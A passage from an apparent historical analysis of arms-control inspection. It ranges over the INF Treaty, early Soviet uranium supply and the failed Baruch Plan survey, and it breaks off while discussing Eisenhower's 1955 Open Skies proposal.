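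Fear of exposure may not have settled British policy on its own. In September 1933 a New Zealand newspaper reported, under the heading *POWERS' ARMS*, that Britain was understood to have accepted French proposals for inspection, including a trial period. In return, Britain wanted a firm French promise to disarm as soon as the trial proved satisfactory. If the report was right, the Cabinet was willing to risk exposure for a large enough concession. The deal would also have been an early example of an inspection-first agreement, because France would have kept its weapons until the trial was over. The newspaper added that messages from Berlin showed alarm at the idea.

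Other countries also had secrets to protect. American officials thought they would give away more information through inspection visits than they would gain, and they especially worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

### How the INF Treaty made inspection safer

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. It is a useful test because the two countries had failed to agree on these missiles a few years earlier. Satellites could count missile silos, but these missiles travelled on vehicles that could move at night, so the treaty needed inspectors.

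In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused because it believed the Americans would use them to learn the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. American officials later realised that the rule would also apply to them. Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods, and could in principle demand to see places with no connection to missiles. Critics in Washington called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, after a breakfast cereal whose factory would have been open to Soviet inspectors. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

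The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower plan. The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage, and anyone who opened the canisters to tell them apart would learn a lot about the permitted missile. American engineers designed an X-ray device to measure the second stage through the canister at the factory gate. It could show whether a banned missile was leaving but revealed little else. Both governments understood that some violations might still escape notice.

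Soviet views changed as well. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, objected to inspections of Soviet forces in Europe. He said they would expose the weakness and disorganisation of the divisions there, and that the inspectors would "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that Soviet opposition to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

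These statements are as close as any to an admission that a trailing power resisted inspection because it was weak. Coe and Vaynman think exposing the weakness would have embarrassed Soviet commanders without helping the United States in a war, so they treat it as evidence that the trade-off was mild. They may underestimate the danger, because an enemy could exploit disorganised divisions, and the vote shows only that the politicians thought the risk acceptable.

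Soviet leaders had other reasons to accept inspection. It would let the Soviet Union see American forces and give Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a better view of his own military industry. A leader who wants an agreement may also be inclined to see its risks as small. Coe and Vaynman's only measure of the trade-off is what the participants said about it, so they cannot easily separate a change in the danger from a change in what Soviet leaders wanted.

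By the end of the talks, the roles had partly reversed. Soviet negotiators offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the Americans had proposed to stop at the gates, and in the last weeks the United States wanted to keep some of its own sites off the list. Weakness alone does not easily explain the change, since the Soviet Union had not become the stronger side. The change would make sense if each government was comparing what a particular visit would reveal with what it would gain.

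### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

Battleships, aircraft and missiles on lorries differ in how much inspection they need and how much else an inspector would see. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, treat these as two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

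Low distinguishability makes the transparency requirement harder to meet, because inspectors have to look more closely to tell a weapon from an ordinary product. High integration makes the security requirement harder to meet, because the equipment sits beside many other activities. A deal may still be possible if a technology has only one of these problems, but the prospects are worst when it has both.

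Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, illustrates the difference with missiles and biology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and looks like nothing else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets. Nuclear power falls in between. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to look inside, but such plants are few and reveal little about a country's tanks or aircraft. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran follows this pattern, providing for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

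Technology can also make inspection less revealing. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines how new tools would affect the trade-off. Better satellites help by allowing agreements that reveal less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* similarly proposes verifying nuclear weapons agreements with remote sensing instead of visits. This would leave some uncertainty about compliance but would be easier to negotiate.

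When a deal does need access, the inspected state needs to know that a device collects only what the two sides agreed. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls this demonstrable control, and Daley asks for the same property in the monitoring of AI computing. The INF sensor came close to providing it, although Soviet officials later complained that its images covered several centimetres more than the treaty allowed. To convince the other side, the inspecting state may have to explain how its equipment works, which can reveal its own secrets. An independent inspectorate could keep the extra information to itself, but only if neither side's spies infiltrated it.

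Filtering what inspectors see doesn't help if the fact that proves compliance is also the secret. A sensor can confirm a missile's type without revealing its design. But a state that promises to keep a weapon off its military bases has to say where the bases are, and no filter can hide those locations from the inspectors.

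## How short of uranium was the Soviet Union after 1945, and what would a survey have shown?

The uranium survey that Baruch proposed would have reported how much ore each country had and where it lay, and those facts were themselves the secret. What the Soviet Union stood to lose depends on what surveyors would have found and how much of it Washington already knew.

### Why uranium set the pace

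Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. A bomb needs either uranium with a much higher share of uranium-235 or plutonium, which a reactor makes from the other 99%. The Soviet Union took the plutonium route first. One bomb uses a few kilograms of plutonium, but a country must collect many tonnes of pure uranium before it can make any plutonium, because a reactor that runs on natural uranium has to be large to work at all.

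According to Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, the first Soviet reactor, F-1 in Moscow, took 46 tonnes of uranium, and the first reactor for producing plutonium, known as A, took another 150. Ichikawa (2021), in *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, relies largely on published Soviet project documents and memoirs. He estimates that the project needed 200 tonnes of uranium metal in 1946–47, but that 150 of them covered both reactors. On either account, the project needed at least 150 tonnes before it could make plutonium in quantity.

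### What the Soviet project had

Russian and Soviet scientists had looked for radioactive minerals since the early 1900s but found little. At the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tonnes of uranium, according to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021), and a large search in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits. By May 1945 the project's main laboratory had seven tonnes of uranium oxide, as its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, reported.

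In the spring of 1945 the NKVD, the secret police who by then ran the mines, counted only 430 tonnes of available ore, according to Mellor. Central Asian ore contained about 0.07% uranium on average, so 430 tonnes of it would have held only 300 kilograms. The figure may instead be an estimate of the uranium still in the ground.

Soviet ore was so poor that miners had to dig a great deal of it to get a little uranium. In 1946 the main Central Asian enterprise, Combine No. 6, mined 18,000 tonnes of ore and produced seven tonnes of uranium from it. This fits Ichikawa's other figures, since the ore would have held about 12.6 tonnes of uranium and Soviet plants recovered only 56% on average. The Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, a mainstay of the American project, typically yielded ore of 65%, according to Summerscales.

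The Soviet Union got uranium from Germany that its own mines could not supply. Search teams followed the Soviet army there in 1945, and one found nearly 100 tonnes of uranium oxide at a bombed factory in Oranienburg. Two physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned from company records that several hundred tonnes had gone elsewhere. Under interrogation, a company manager said it was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and the physicists found more than 100 tonnes in the tenth they visited, in barrels at a tannery.

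Kurchatov put the whole haul at 300 tonnes of oxide and other compounds and, according to Khariton, believed that it saved the project a year. If all of it was oxide, it contained about 250 tonnes of uranium. Oleynikov concludes that this was enough for the first loads of both reactors. About 100 tonnes came from Congo ore that Germany acquired after occupying Belgium, so the first Soviet reactors probably ran partly on uranium from the colony that had supplied the American bomb.

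New mining also depended on territory that the Red Army had occupied. Soviet troops were preparing the mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia (Joachimsthal in German) before the two governments signed an agreement on 23 November 1945. The Soviet Union also took uranium from Bulgaria and from Saxony, in its zone of Germany. Czech and Saxon ore contained about 0.15% uranium, about twice the average for Central Asian ore.

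In 1946 the Soviet atomic project received 100.8 tonnes of uranium, of which 62 came from abroad. That leaves 38.8 tonnes for Soviet mines, but Ichikawa also gives production figures for Central Asia, Ukraine and the North Caucasus that add up to only about 20. So the foreign share of new supply was at least three-fifths. It had grown by 1953, when domestic output was 28 times its 1946 level and deliveries from Eastern Europe were 90 times their 1946 level.

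The sources disagree about when uranium stopped holding the project back. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), the Soviet Union was mining enough by 1948 for industrial-scale enrichment. Ichikawa dates this to 1949, when new mines in Ukraine and the North Caucasus secured supplies for the reactors and the enrichment plant. But if Oleynikov is right about the German oxide, the project already had the uranium for its first bomb in 1945, and the remaining work was to purify it and build the reactors. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, F-1 started up on 25 December 1946, and the production reactor was working satisfactorily in the autumn of 1948. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Uranium supplies remained tight until prospectors found large deposits in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan in the 1950s,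 partly by measuring radiation from aircraft.

### Buying up the world's ore

The United States and Britain meanwhile tried to make sure that nobody else had uranium. In 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and thorium around the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, led the effort. To keep the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project passed tens of millions of dollars through his personal bank account. To find the ore, Groves's staff went through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. The United States had thus done its own world uranium survey before it proposed an international one.

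Groves (1945) reported the results on 3 December 1945 in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*. He wrote that the Trust's member countries and their suppliers controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium. He described Russian resources as "far inferior" and wrote that in all probability the Soviet Union could not exploit them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He thought that low-grade ore might matter over ten years or more if cost were ignored, and 65% of that ore lay in Russia and Argentina.

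The Soviet government did roughly what Groves's condition described. It spent 196 million roubles on Combine No. 6 in 1946 and sent prisoners to work in the mines. Groves also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union had already taken about three times that much uranium oxide and other compounds from Germany. In his letter, Groves mentioned neither the German stocks nor Czechoslovakia, which had signed its agreement with Moscow ten days earlier.

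The committee of American, British and Canadian officials that oversaw the Trust discussed the letter that month. Groves told them there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. He asked them to reaffirm the policy of seeking exclusive control of all supplies "wherever they might be situated", and they agreed. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, saw no alternative until the powers reached a wider arrangement. The Trust hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. Even the Americans felt short of uranium, and in 1946 Groves approved a reactor project meant to ease the shortage, according to the Idaho National Laboratory.

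Groves wanted to keep his findings from other countries and from American citizens who might profit from them. But Stalin learned some of what the Trust knew from Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington who spied for Moscow. Soviet leaders may therefore have known that the Americans thought the Soviet Union was short of ore.

### What the Americans expected

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had to predict when the Soviet Union would build its first bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the office's forecasts and one from Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee.

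| Date of forecast | Source | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | CIA office | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | CIA office | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | CIA office | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA office | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British committee | January 1951 |
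| 24 August 1949 | CIA office | Same as its July 1948 forecast |

The last forecast came five days before the Soviet test. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and the pace of the American project. They thought the lack of good ore cancelled out any help Moscow had from German scientists or spies. Groves also had industrial reasons, telling the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1948 that the Soviet Union lacked the "precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to come close to matching the Manhattan Project.

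One piece of evidence pointed the other way. In December 1946 a chemical engineer told the Americans in Berlin that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, was making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Manufacturers can use very pure calcium to extract uranium metal, and no other industry needed so much of it. By mid-January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case, recalled in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the tip was the lead American atomic intelligence had been waiting for.

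The calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts inferred that the Soviet Union was building two large reactors, but concluded that it lacked the ore to run them. They estimated that it had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve.

Steury finds it incredible that the office paid so little attention to Bitterfeld, and he calls its confidence in the ore figures misplaced. Soviet records show, however, that the calcium alone would have led the analysts to overrate Soviet output, since sixty tons a month is about 700 a year, seven times what the project received in 1946. Their ore figures were not too low either. The 514 tons of oxide would contain roughly 400 tonnes of uranium, while the German haul and the 1946 deliveries total about 350, if Kurchatov's and Ichikawa's figures do not overlap. Soviet geologists put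 domestic reserves at about 1,400 tonnes in January 1947, less than the American figure, though the Americans may have been counting Eastern Europe too.

The analysts overestimated how much uranium a first bomb required. They compared the Soviet stock with the needs of two very large reactors, found it too small, and took this as a sign that the programme was in trouble. But 400 tonnes was about twice what F-1 and the first production reactor needed.

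### What surveyors would have found

If international surveyors had started work in January 1947, with access to every mine under Soviet control and to all stocks above ground, they would have confirmed Washington's belief that the Soviet Union's known ore was scarce and poor. Their findings would have been misleading about its future supply, however, because estimated Soviet reserves had grown to 265,000 tonnes by the mid-1960s.

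The dependence on occupied territory would have been more surprising. Western intelligence knew that ore was moving from Jáchymov to a uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, and a later CIA report even placed the mine offices next to the town hall. But outsiders had little idea how much ore was involved. In August 1948 an American congressman announced that the Soviets, using German prisoners, had raised output at Jáchymov to 200 tons of ore a year, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Uranium Mining* (1948). At Jáchymov's average grade, that much ore contained about 300 kilograms of uranium, whereas Czechoslovakia had supplied 14.5 tonnes in 1946 alone.

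A survey would have shown that at least three-fifths of new Soviet uranium came from countries that the Red Army had entered less than three years earlier. Mellor points out that those mines lay on the front line of the Cold War. An American government that knew the proportion would have had a new reason to press for Soviet withdrawal from Central Europe, and in a war it would have known which mines to bomb first.

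The surveyors would have found mines inside the Soviet Union that Western analysts could not locate. The analysts knew that a former director of the Jáchymov mines was prospecting near Tashkent, but they had no direct evidence of the deposits then in use. Historians still disagree about where these deposits were and how rich they were. Steury puts them in the Ural Mountains and says that Soviet ore often contained as little as 1–2% uranium. According to Ichikawa's sources, the mines were in Central Asia, Ukraine and the North Caucasus, and their ore contained less than a tenth as much uranium. Ichikawa's account is probably the better guide, since it draws on the project's records.

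Combine No. 6 had 9,897 employees in April 1947, nearly a quarter of everyone working for the directorate in charge of the bomb project. Inspectors visiting its mines would almost certainly have seen that prisoners worked there. That would have embarrassed the Soviet government abroad but been of little use to an enemy in a war.

The survey would have implied different dates for a Soviet bomb depending on whether it covered stocks as well as mines. Baruch had asked for complete information on world "supplies", which could mean mines or stocks. A survey of mines alone would have missed the German oxide and left the Americans more confident that they had until 1953. Surveyors who also counted stocks would have found 46 tonnes of uranium in a Moscow laboratory, inside a reactor that had just started up.

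That discovery would have changed the American forecast. The analysts' earliest date, January 1950, assumed that the Soviet Union had reached only the pilot-reactor stage by June 1947 and would then move as fast as the United States had. The Americans took 31 months to get from their first reactor in December 1942 to their first test in July 1945. Counting 31 months from F-1's actual start gives July 1949, a month before the Soviet test.

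## Why did the Soviet Union refuse to begin with a raw-materials survey in 1946?

Soviet leaders had much to hide from surveyors, but nobody offered them a survey on its own. Baruch proposed it as the first step of a plan that also covered ownership of uranium, inspection of factories, punishment of violators and the eventual elimination of the American bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the whole plan, so its reasons for disliking the survey have to be inferred from what officials on both sides said and wrote about the separate parts.

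### Why American planners put the survey first

Lilienthal's board of consultants put raw materials first because no country can make a bomb without uranium, however much its scientists know. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) called control of raw materials "the first job that the Authority must undertake". Surveying would continue after the first stage. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces a passage in which the agency runs "continuous surveys" to find new deposits and owns or leases every useful source. The consultants knew this meant sending people into foreign territory, and they described access as both a technical and a political problem.

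The board divided the steps of its plan into two kinds. Some, including control of raw materials, had to come in a particular order for the system to work. Governments could negotiate the timing of the others, which included American concessions such as transferring plants and ending bomb production. The board thought the timing of these concessions might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether it worked. The plan therefore put the survey at the start and set no date for the American concessions.

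The board also allowed for a charter that limited the Authority's early freedom "to alter the national distribution of raw materials". Under such a charter, a country short of uranium could have revealed its shortage without getting more ore, at least at first. The board listed America's raw materials, bombs and bomb-making plants among the advantages whose transfer needed careful scheduling. It assured readers that if the plan broke down, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

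The United States would also have had to disclose some information. Like every participating country, it would have had to give the Authority everything it knew about raw materials, and the Authority might have kept accounts of production in American plants from its earliest days.

As the plan moved through Washington, the survey also became a test of other countries' intentions. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a Congressional Research Service study, the consultants' first draft contained no stages beyond a raw-materials survey as a necessary first step, and Acheson's committee made them add some. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, argued that introducing international control in a single step would leave the Soviets stronger, since they had kept their large armies. Groves wanted the stages to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed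 them". Acheson saw the opening phase as a test of whether other countries meant to cooperate, and he wanted to go no further if they did not. The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the plan, but they gave way. By Acheson's reasoning, a government that opened its mines and then quarrelled with the surveyors would have failed the test.

### Who would own the uranium?

Baruch's advisers kept the survey as the first step but disliked the idea of the Authority owning mines. Searls, the delegation's mining engineer, doubted that one body could manage all the world's sources. A mining executive warned Baruch that international managers would upset wages and leave people dissatisfied. John Hancock, another adviser, thought a country would reject foreign ownership if its uranium was a by-product of mining important to its economy.

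Baruch settled on the word "dominion", which could leave the mines in national hands. But a second American memorandum to the UN commission gave the Authority "complete and absolute ownership of all uranium and thorium produced".

Losing control of its uranium output would have hurt the Soviet Union more than the survey. Surveyors could report how little uranium a mine yielded, but an owner of the output could stop it from reaching a reactor. In the summer of 1946 the Soviet project was still preparing the uranium for its first reactors. If the Authority had taken over the output in the opening stage, it could have halted the Soviet bomb while the United States kept its own bombs. A government determined to build a bomb would have refused this whether its ore was scarce or plentiful.

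### What American officials hoped to learn

American officials discussed what they might learn about the Soviet Union, but they wrote more about its intentions than its mines. On 5 April 1946 Oppenheimer went over the consultants' report with members of the delegation at Baruch's home. Hancock noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer thought it important to know "what Russia has, what she plans to do". Oppenheimer may have meant ordinary intelligence work, since nothing in the note connects the remark with the survey. He also thought the plan "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system", and suggested making an honourable offer to find out whether Moscow was willing to cooperate.

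John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, came closer to treating access as a goal in itself. According to Wu, he asked whether the plan might be a way "to alter Russia's closed society". Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think talks on atomic energy could settle the basic disputes between the two countries.

Acheson saw that the two sides were unequal, but he took the inequality as a reason to doubt Soviet sincerity. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Lindsay, 1946) records him discussing, on 8 November 1946, how to answer a Soviet proposal for general disarmament. He wanted to reply that nearly a year of talks on atomic weapons, where the Americans were strongest and the Russians weakest, had achieved nothing. He reasoned that if Moscow would not disarm there, it could hardly be sincere about disarming where it held the advantage.

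Baruch's plan put inspection well before abolition, so even a sincere government in the weaker position might have refused it. The argument would hold if the talks had been about abolition alone, because a state without bombs gains most from a ban.

None of these officials described the survey as a way to count Soviet ore or find targets. One reason may be that Groves had already compiled his own estimates of the world's uranium and was confident in them.

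### American raw-material secrets

The United States had its own secrets about raw materials. If it had told the Authority everything it knew about them, it would have had to reveal its policy of seeking exclusive control of ore and the purchases of the Combined Development Trust. Even officials with clearance used a cover name for the Trust. Lilienthal called it the "Insecticide" Committee in his top-secret *Memorandum by the Chairman-Designate of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Truman was also concerned about supply. Lilienthal noted in *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that on 16 April 1947 Truman asked him whether the raw-materials picture had improved, and he began his answer with imports from Belgium.

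Disclosing these arrangements would have embarrassed the United States and perhaps raised the prices it paid. It would also have weakened the American case for international control, since the United States was buying up the material it proposed to share. In November 1948 Ristić, the Yugoslav delegate at the UN General Assembly, accused the Americans of wanting possession of all the world's sources of atomic raw materials, according to the United Nations' *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948). The accusation was closer to the truth than most of his listeners could have known, because the arrangements were secret.

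Revealing uranium sources would still have been less dangerous for the United States than for the Soviet Union, because Stalin had no atomic bombs to use against the Congolese mines that supplied the United States.

### What Soviet delegates said in public

Gromyko objected to inspection mainly on grounds of sovereignty. In July 1946 he told a committee of the UN commission that the proposed inspection was "not reconcilable with the principle of sovereignty of states". Baruch answered in October that every treaty takes away some sovereignty, and that states sign treaties freely because they benefit from them.

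The commission then softened the plan on the point that had troubled American mining interests. In its first report, in December 1946, it said that international ownership of mines and unmined ore was not mandatory and that control would begin when ore left the ground. It still wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to every participating country, and it defined inspection to include aerial and ground surveys. Gromyko knew of the change, because a telegram to Moscow on 19 December, translated by the Wilson Center (1946), relays the wording about extraction. The Soviet representative nevertheless took no part in discussing the draft, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946).

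When the Security Council took up the report early in 1947, Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and predicted that it would lead to interference in the "internal affairs and internal life of States". International ownership of the mines was no longer compulsory, but the commission had not ruled it out for the plants that made bomb material.

On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union presented its own control proposals. Wu reports that it would accept periodic inspections of declared facilities but not inspectors stationed permanently in a country. In the commission's usage, declared facilities included mines and ore mills. American officials dismissed the proposals as "concerned chiefly with bookkeeping and reports", and the majority complained that the Soviet position virtually ignored undeclared sites. A critic of the majority, in a document held at the National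 Library of New Zealand, argued that the Americans had first insisted on inspection and then, when Moscow offered it, demanded ownership of raw materials as well. The charge is only partly fair, since Lilienthal's board had rejected inspection without ownership in March 1946.

Ristić, speaking for Yugoslavia, made the most direct complaint about spying, saying that control from the mine onwards would turn the agency into "a vast international espionage centre". He supported the Soviet draft, but Yugoslavia had broken with Moscow that summer, so his words are indirect evidence of what Soviet officials feared.

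The Soviet Union had put the ban first in its 1946 draft and left control for later, but by August 1949 it wanted two conventions, one on prohibition and one on control, to take effect simultaneously. At a private meeting on 16 August, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin still maintained that without a ban there would be no reason for control. The British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, replied that those who had atomic weapons "must be protected before they would give them up". The United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949) records the exchange, which took place thirteen days before the first Soviet atomic test.

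In these statements, no Soviet delegate objected to the survey by itself or said that ore was scarce. Gromyko had even proposed in June 1946 that a committee discuss the sources and locations of raw materials.

### What Stalin and Molotov told each other

Some of Stalin's cables from the autumn of 1946 are now open. The Wilson Center commentary on them also describes a letter of 12 October from Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation. He wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and to Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the bomb project. Skobeltsyn thought the delegation was stuck in "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether.

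On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov put a four-point disarmament proposal to the General Assembly and warned that one side might answer the other's atomic bombs with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else". The Americans attacked the proposal for omitting control. On 7 November Molotov therefore asked Stalin to let him add a fifth point, which called for permanent control within the Security Council system and "special inspection bodies".

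Stalin agreed two days later and did not object that inspectors might see too much. His only comment was that inspectors for atomic energy should be separate from those for general arms reductions, since the reductions would be temporary and atomic control would be permanent.

This could mean that Stalin feared inspection less than his diplomats' speeches suggest, or that he did not expect the inspectors to come. The timing favours the second reading, because the fifth point answered public criticism and Skobeltsyn had recommended a change for the sake of the Soviet position. The Wilson Center commentary also cautions that the attention Stalin and Molotov gave to the talks does not show that they thought agreement possible or desirable. If Stalin expected the offer to fail, we can infer little from it about the risks he would have accepted.

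A draft directive of November 1948, in the same collection, instructs the Soviet delegation that national quotas on atomic production, a Western idea, are of no use without a ban on the weapons. This private instruction matches the public argument. It does not prove that the argument was sincere, since governments also give their diplomats a line to repeat, but it is better evidence than a speech.

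About forty years after the talks, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up making his own bomb and that Stalin knew Truman would keep his. Gromyko was recalling this in old age, but his account agrees with the crash atomic programme Stalin had ordered in August 1945.

### Which reasons survive changes in the offer?

The American and Soviet proposals changed between 1946 and 1949, which allows a rough test of the explanations. If one objection had been decisive, Moscow should have become more willing to agree when the other side removed it.

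Foreign ownership of mines cannot by itself explain Gromyko's refusal in 1946. The commission made ownership optional in December 1946, and the Soviet Union still abstained on the report, even though Gromyko knew of the change. Ownership returned in the commission's second report in September 1947, this time as a trust that the agency would hold for all the signatories, so Gromyko did have a real grievance about ownership in general.

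The test is less clear for espionage. The second report contained 21 proposals on inspections, surveys and exploration, some of which required warrants or a court's permission. Wu thinks this detail might have eased Soviet fears, but it did not. However, the same chapter gave the agency power to visit "any accessible place", so a government afraid of spies could reasonably have found the warrants only slightly reassuring. The Soviet Union also preferred periodic visits to resident inspectors, which suggests such a fear, because a resident sees more.

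The Soviet Union's defense of the veto is hard to separate from its fear of inspection. During the drafting of the first report, Mexico proposed that no government should have the power, through a veto or otherwise, "to obstruct the course of control or inspection". The drafting committee could not agree on the amendment. A state that could veto an agency's decisions might limit what surveyors saw, or at least prevent punishment for what they found. But Soviet diplomats also defended the veto in many other matters, so their defense of it here does not show that they were thinking about uranium.

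The American stockpile is the best-documented reason. In 1946, 1948 and 1949, Soviet delegates objected to control while the Americans kept their bombs, and the private 1948 directive contains the same objection. Moscow also moved furthest on this point, from a ban on the bomb before control to both at the same time. The United States and Britain never offered a simultaneous ban and control, so nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have honoured such an agreement.

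Stalin's decision to build a bomb explains why he would have refused any binding plan that stopped him, but it does not rule out the other reasons. A leader with a secret bomb project especially needs to keep surveyors away, and he may also resent his rival's monopoly. The decision also does not show that he would have refused every possible order of steps, because he started building when only the United States had bombs and no plan had been proposed.

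### Is the fear of exposing scarcity on record?

The idea that Moscow refused the survey to hide its lack of uranium is an inference from the fact that the Soviet Union was short of ore at the time. Neither the public speeches nor the Stalin–Molotov correspondence gives scarcity as a reason, and neither Wu nor the Wilson Center commentary mentions ore. Wu traces Soviet opposition to the principle of sovereignty, while the commentary points to the bomb project and to Stalin's wish to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly.

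Uranium was no longer holding back the Soviet project by 1949, yet Tsarapkin still refused control without a ban, which counts against this explanation. But the evidence is weak, because by then the Soviet Union had a bomb almost ready to test and so had a new reason for secrecy.

The Soviet proposals of June 1947 are harder to explain by a fear of revealing scarcity. Inspectors at declared mines would have seen how poor the ore was, and leaving mines off the list would have made the country look even poorer. The proposals would have better suited a state hiding a bomb project, because it could have left its secret plants off the list. This assumes that the majority was right that the Soviet plan did little to find undeclared sites, and that Moscow meant the plan seriously.

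Washington would have learned little new from a survey about how poor Soviet ore was, and Stalin may have known from Maclean how much Washington already knew. It would have learned more from the German oxide and the reactor in Moscow, which showed that the Soviet Union was closer to a bomb than the CIA thought. Stalin may therefore have been hiding progress, as Japan hid its strength before 1904. He did have a weakness in his uranium supply, which relied on mines in occupied countries.

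Papers from the people who knew the ore figures could settle the matter. Skobeltsyn's letter went to Beria as well as Molotov, so Beria, who headed the bomb project, was following the talks. The most useful papers would be his reply, or advice from Kurchatov or the mining directorate on what international surveyors would discover. A warning that they would find too little ore would support the scarcity explanation, while a warning about the reactor or the camps would point to other secrets. If Gromyko's instructions from before June 1946 covered only the veto and the American monopoly, that would further weaken the scarcity explanation. It would also help to know when Maclean's reports reached Moscow, because Stalin had less reason to guard a secret once he knew the Americans had guessed it.

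## Why did Khrushchev turn down Open Skies in 1955?

The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan in 1946 gives little idea of how much the Soviet Union feared inspection, because nobody had offered it a survey on its own. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower offered almost nothing but inspection. Stalin had died two years earlier, and the Soviet Union now had nuclear weapons, though far fewer than the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the leader of the Communist Party, rejected the offer the same afternoon. His son Sergei later wrote that Khrushchev was afraid of showing how weak the country was.

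### What Eisenhower proposed

The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva that month. Eisenhower's *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), delivered on 21 July, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and open their territory to each other's photographic aircraft. Each side could take as many pictures as it liked and study them at home. The plan soon became known as Open Skies.

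Eisenhower proposed inspection first and reductions in weapons later. The United States was ready to test a system of inspection and, "when that system is proved, then to reduce armaments" as far as the system allowed. His plan was vaguer than Baruch's inspection-first plan because he did not say which weapons his country would give up or when. He started with inspection because nobody had found a reliable way to check that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles later said that aerial inspection would still make a surprise attack impossible, and he thought no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping a nuclear reply.

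The exchange also left out the most valuable American secret. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, told the council a week after the speech that the plan did not cover the design of nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower agreed. Each country would have revealed where its forces were, but the United States would have kept its lead in weapon design.

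### Did its authors want the Soviet Union to accept?

The idea came from a group of advisers who met at Quantico, Virginia, in June 1955 under Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president. Their report called for free overflights and mutual inspection of military installations. According to an editors' note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, Rockefeller, Stassen and three senior defence figures discussed these ideas in Paris and recommended them to Eisenhower by telegram on 19 July. Eisenhower decided on 20 July to use them. He and his advisers kept the plan from the British, the French and most of their own delegation, though they hinted that a statement might come.

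Parts of this history look like preparation for a propaganda contest. *Critique of the Quantico Papers* (Taquey, 1955) described the papers as a list of tactical moves "for exacting from the enemy genuine concessions without sacrifice of deterrent strength". That description covers all the papers, and the overflights were one item in them. Rockefeller also gave Dulles a booklet called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Dulles (1955) recorded his irritation in *Memorandum of a Conversation*, but he mainly complained that the president was taking foreign-policy advice from outside the State Department.

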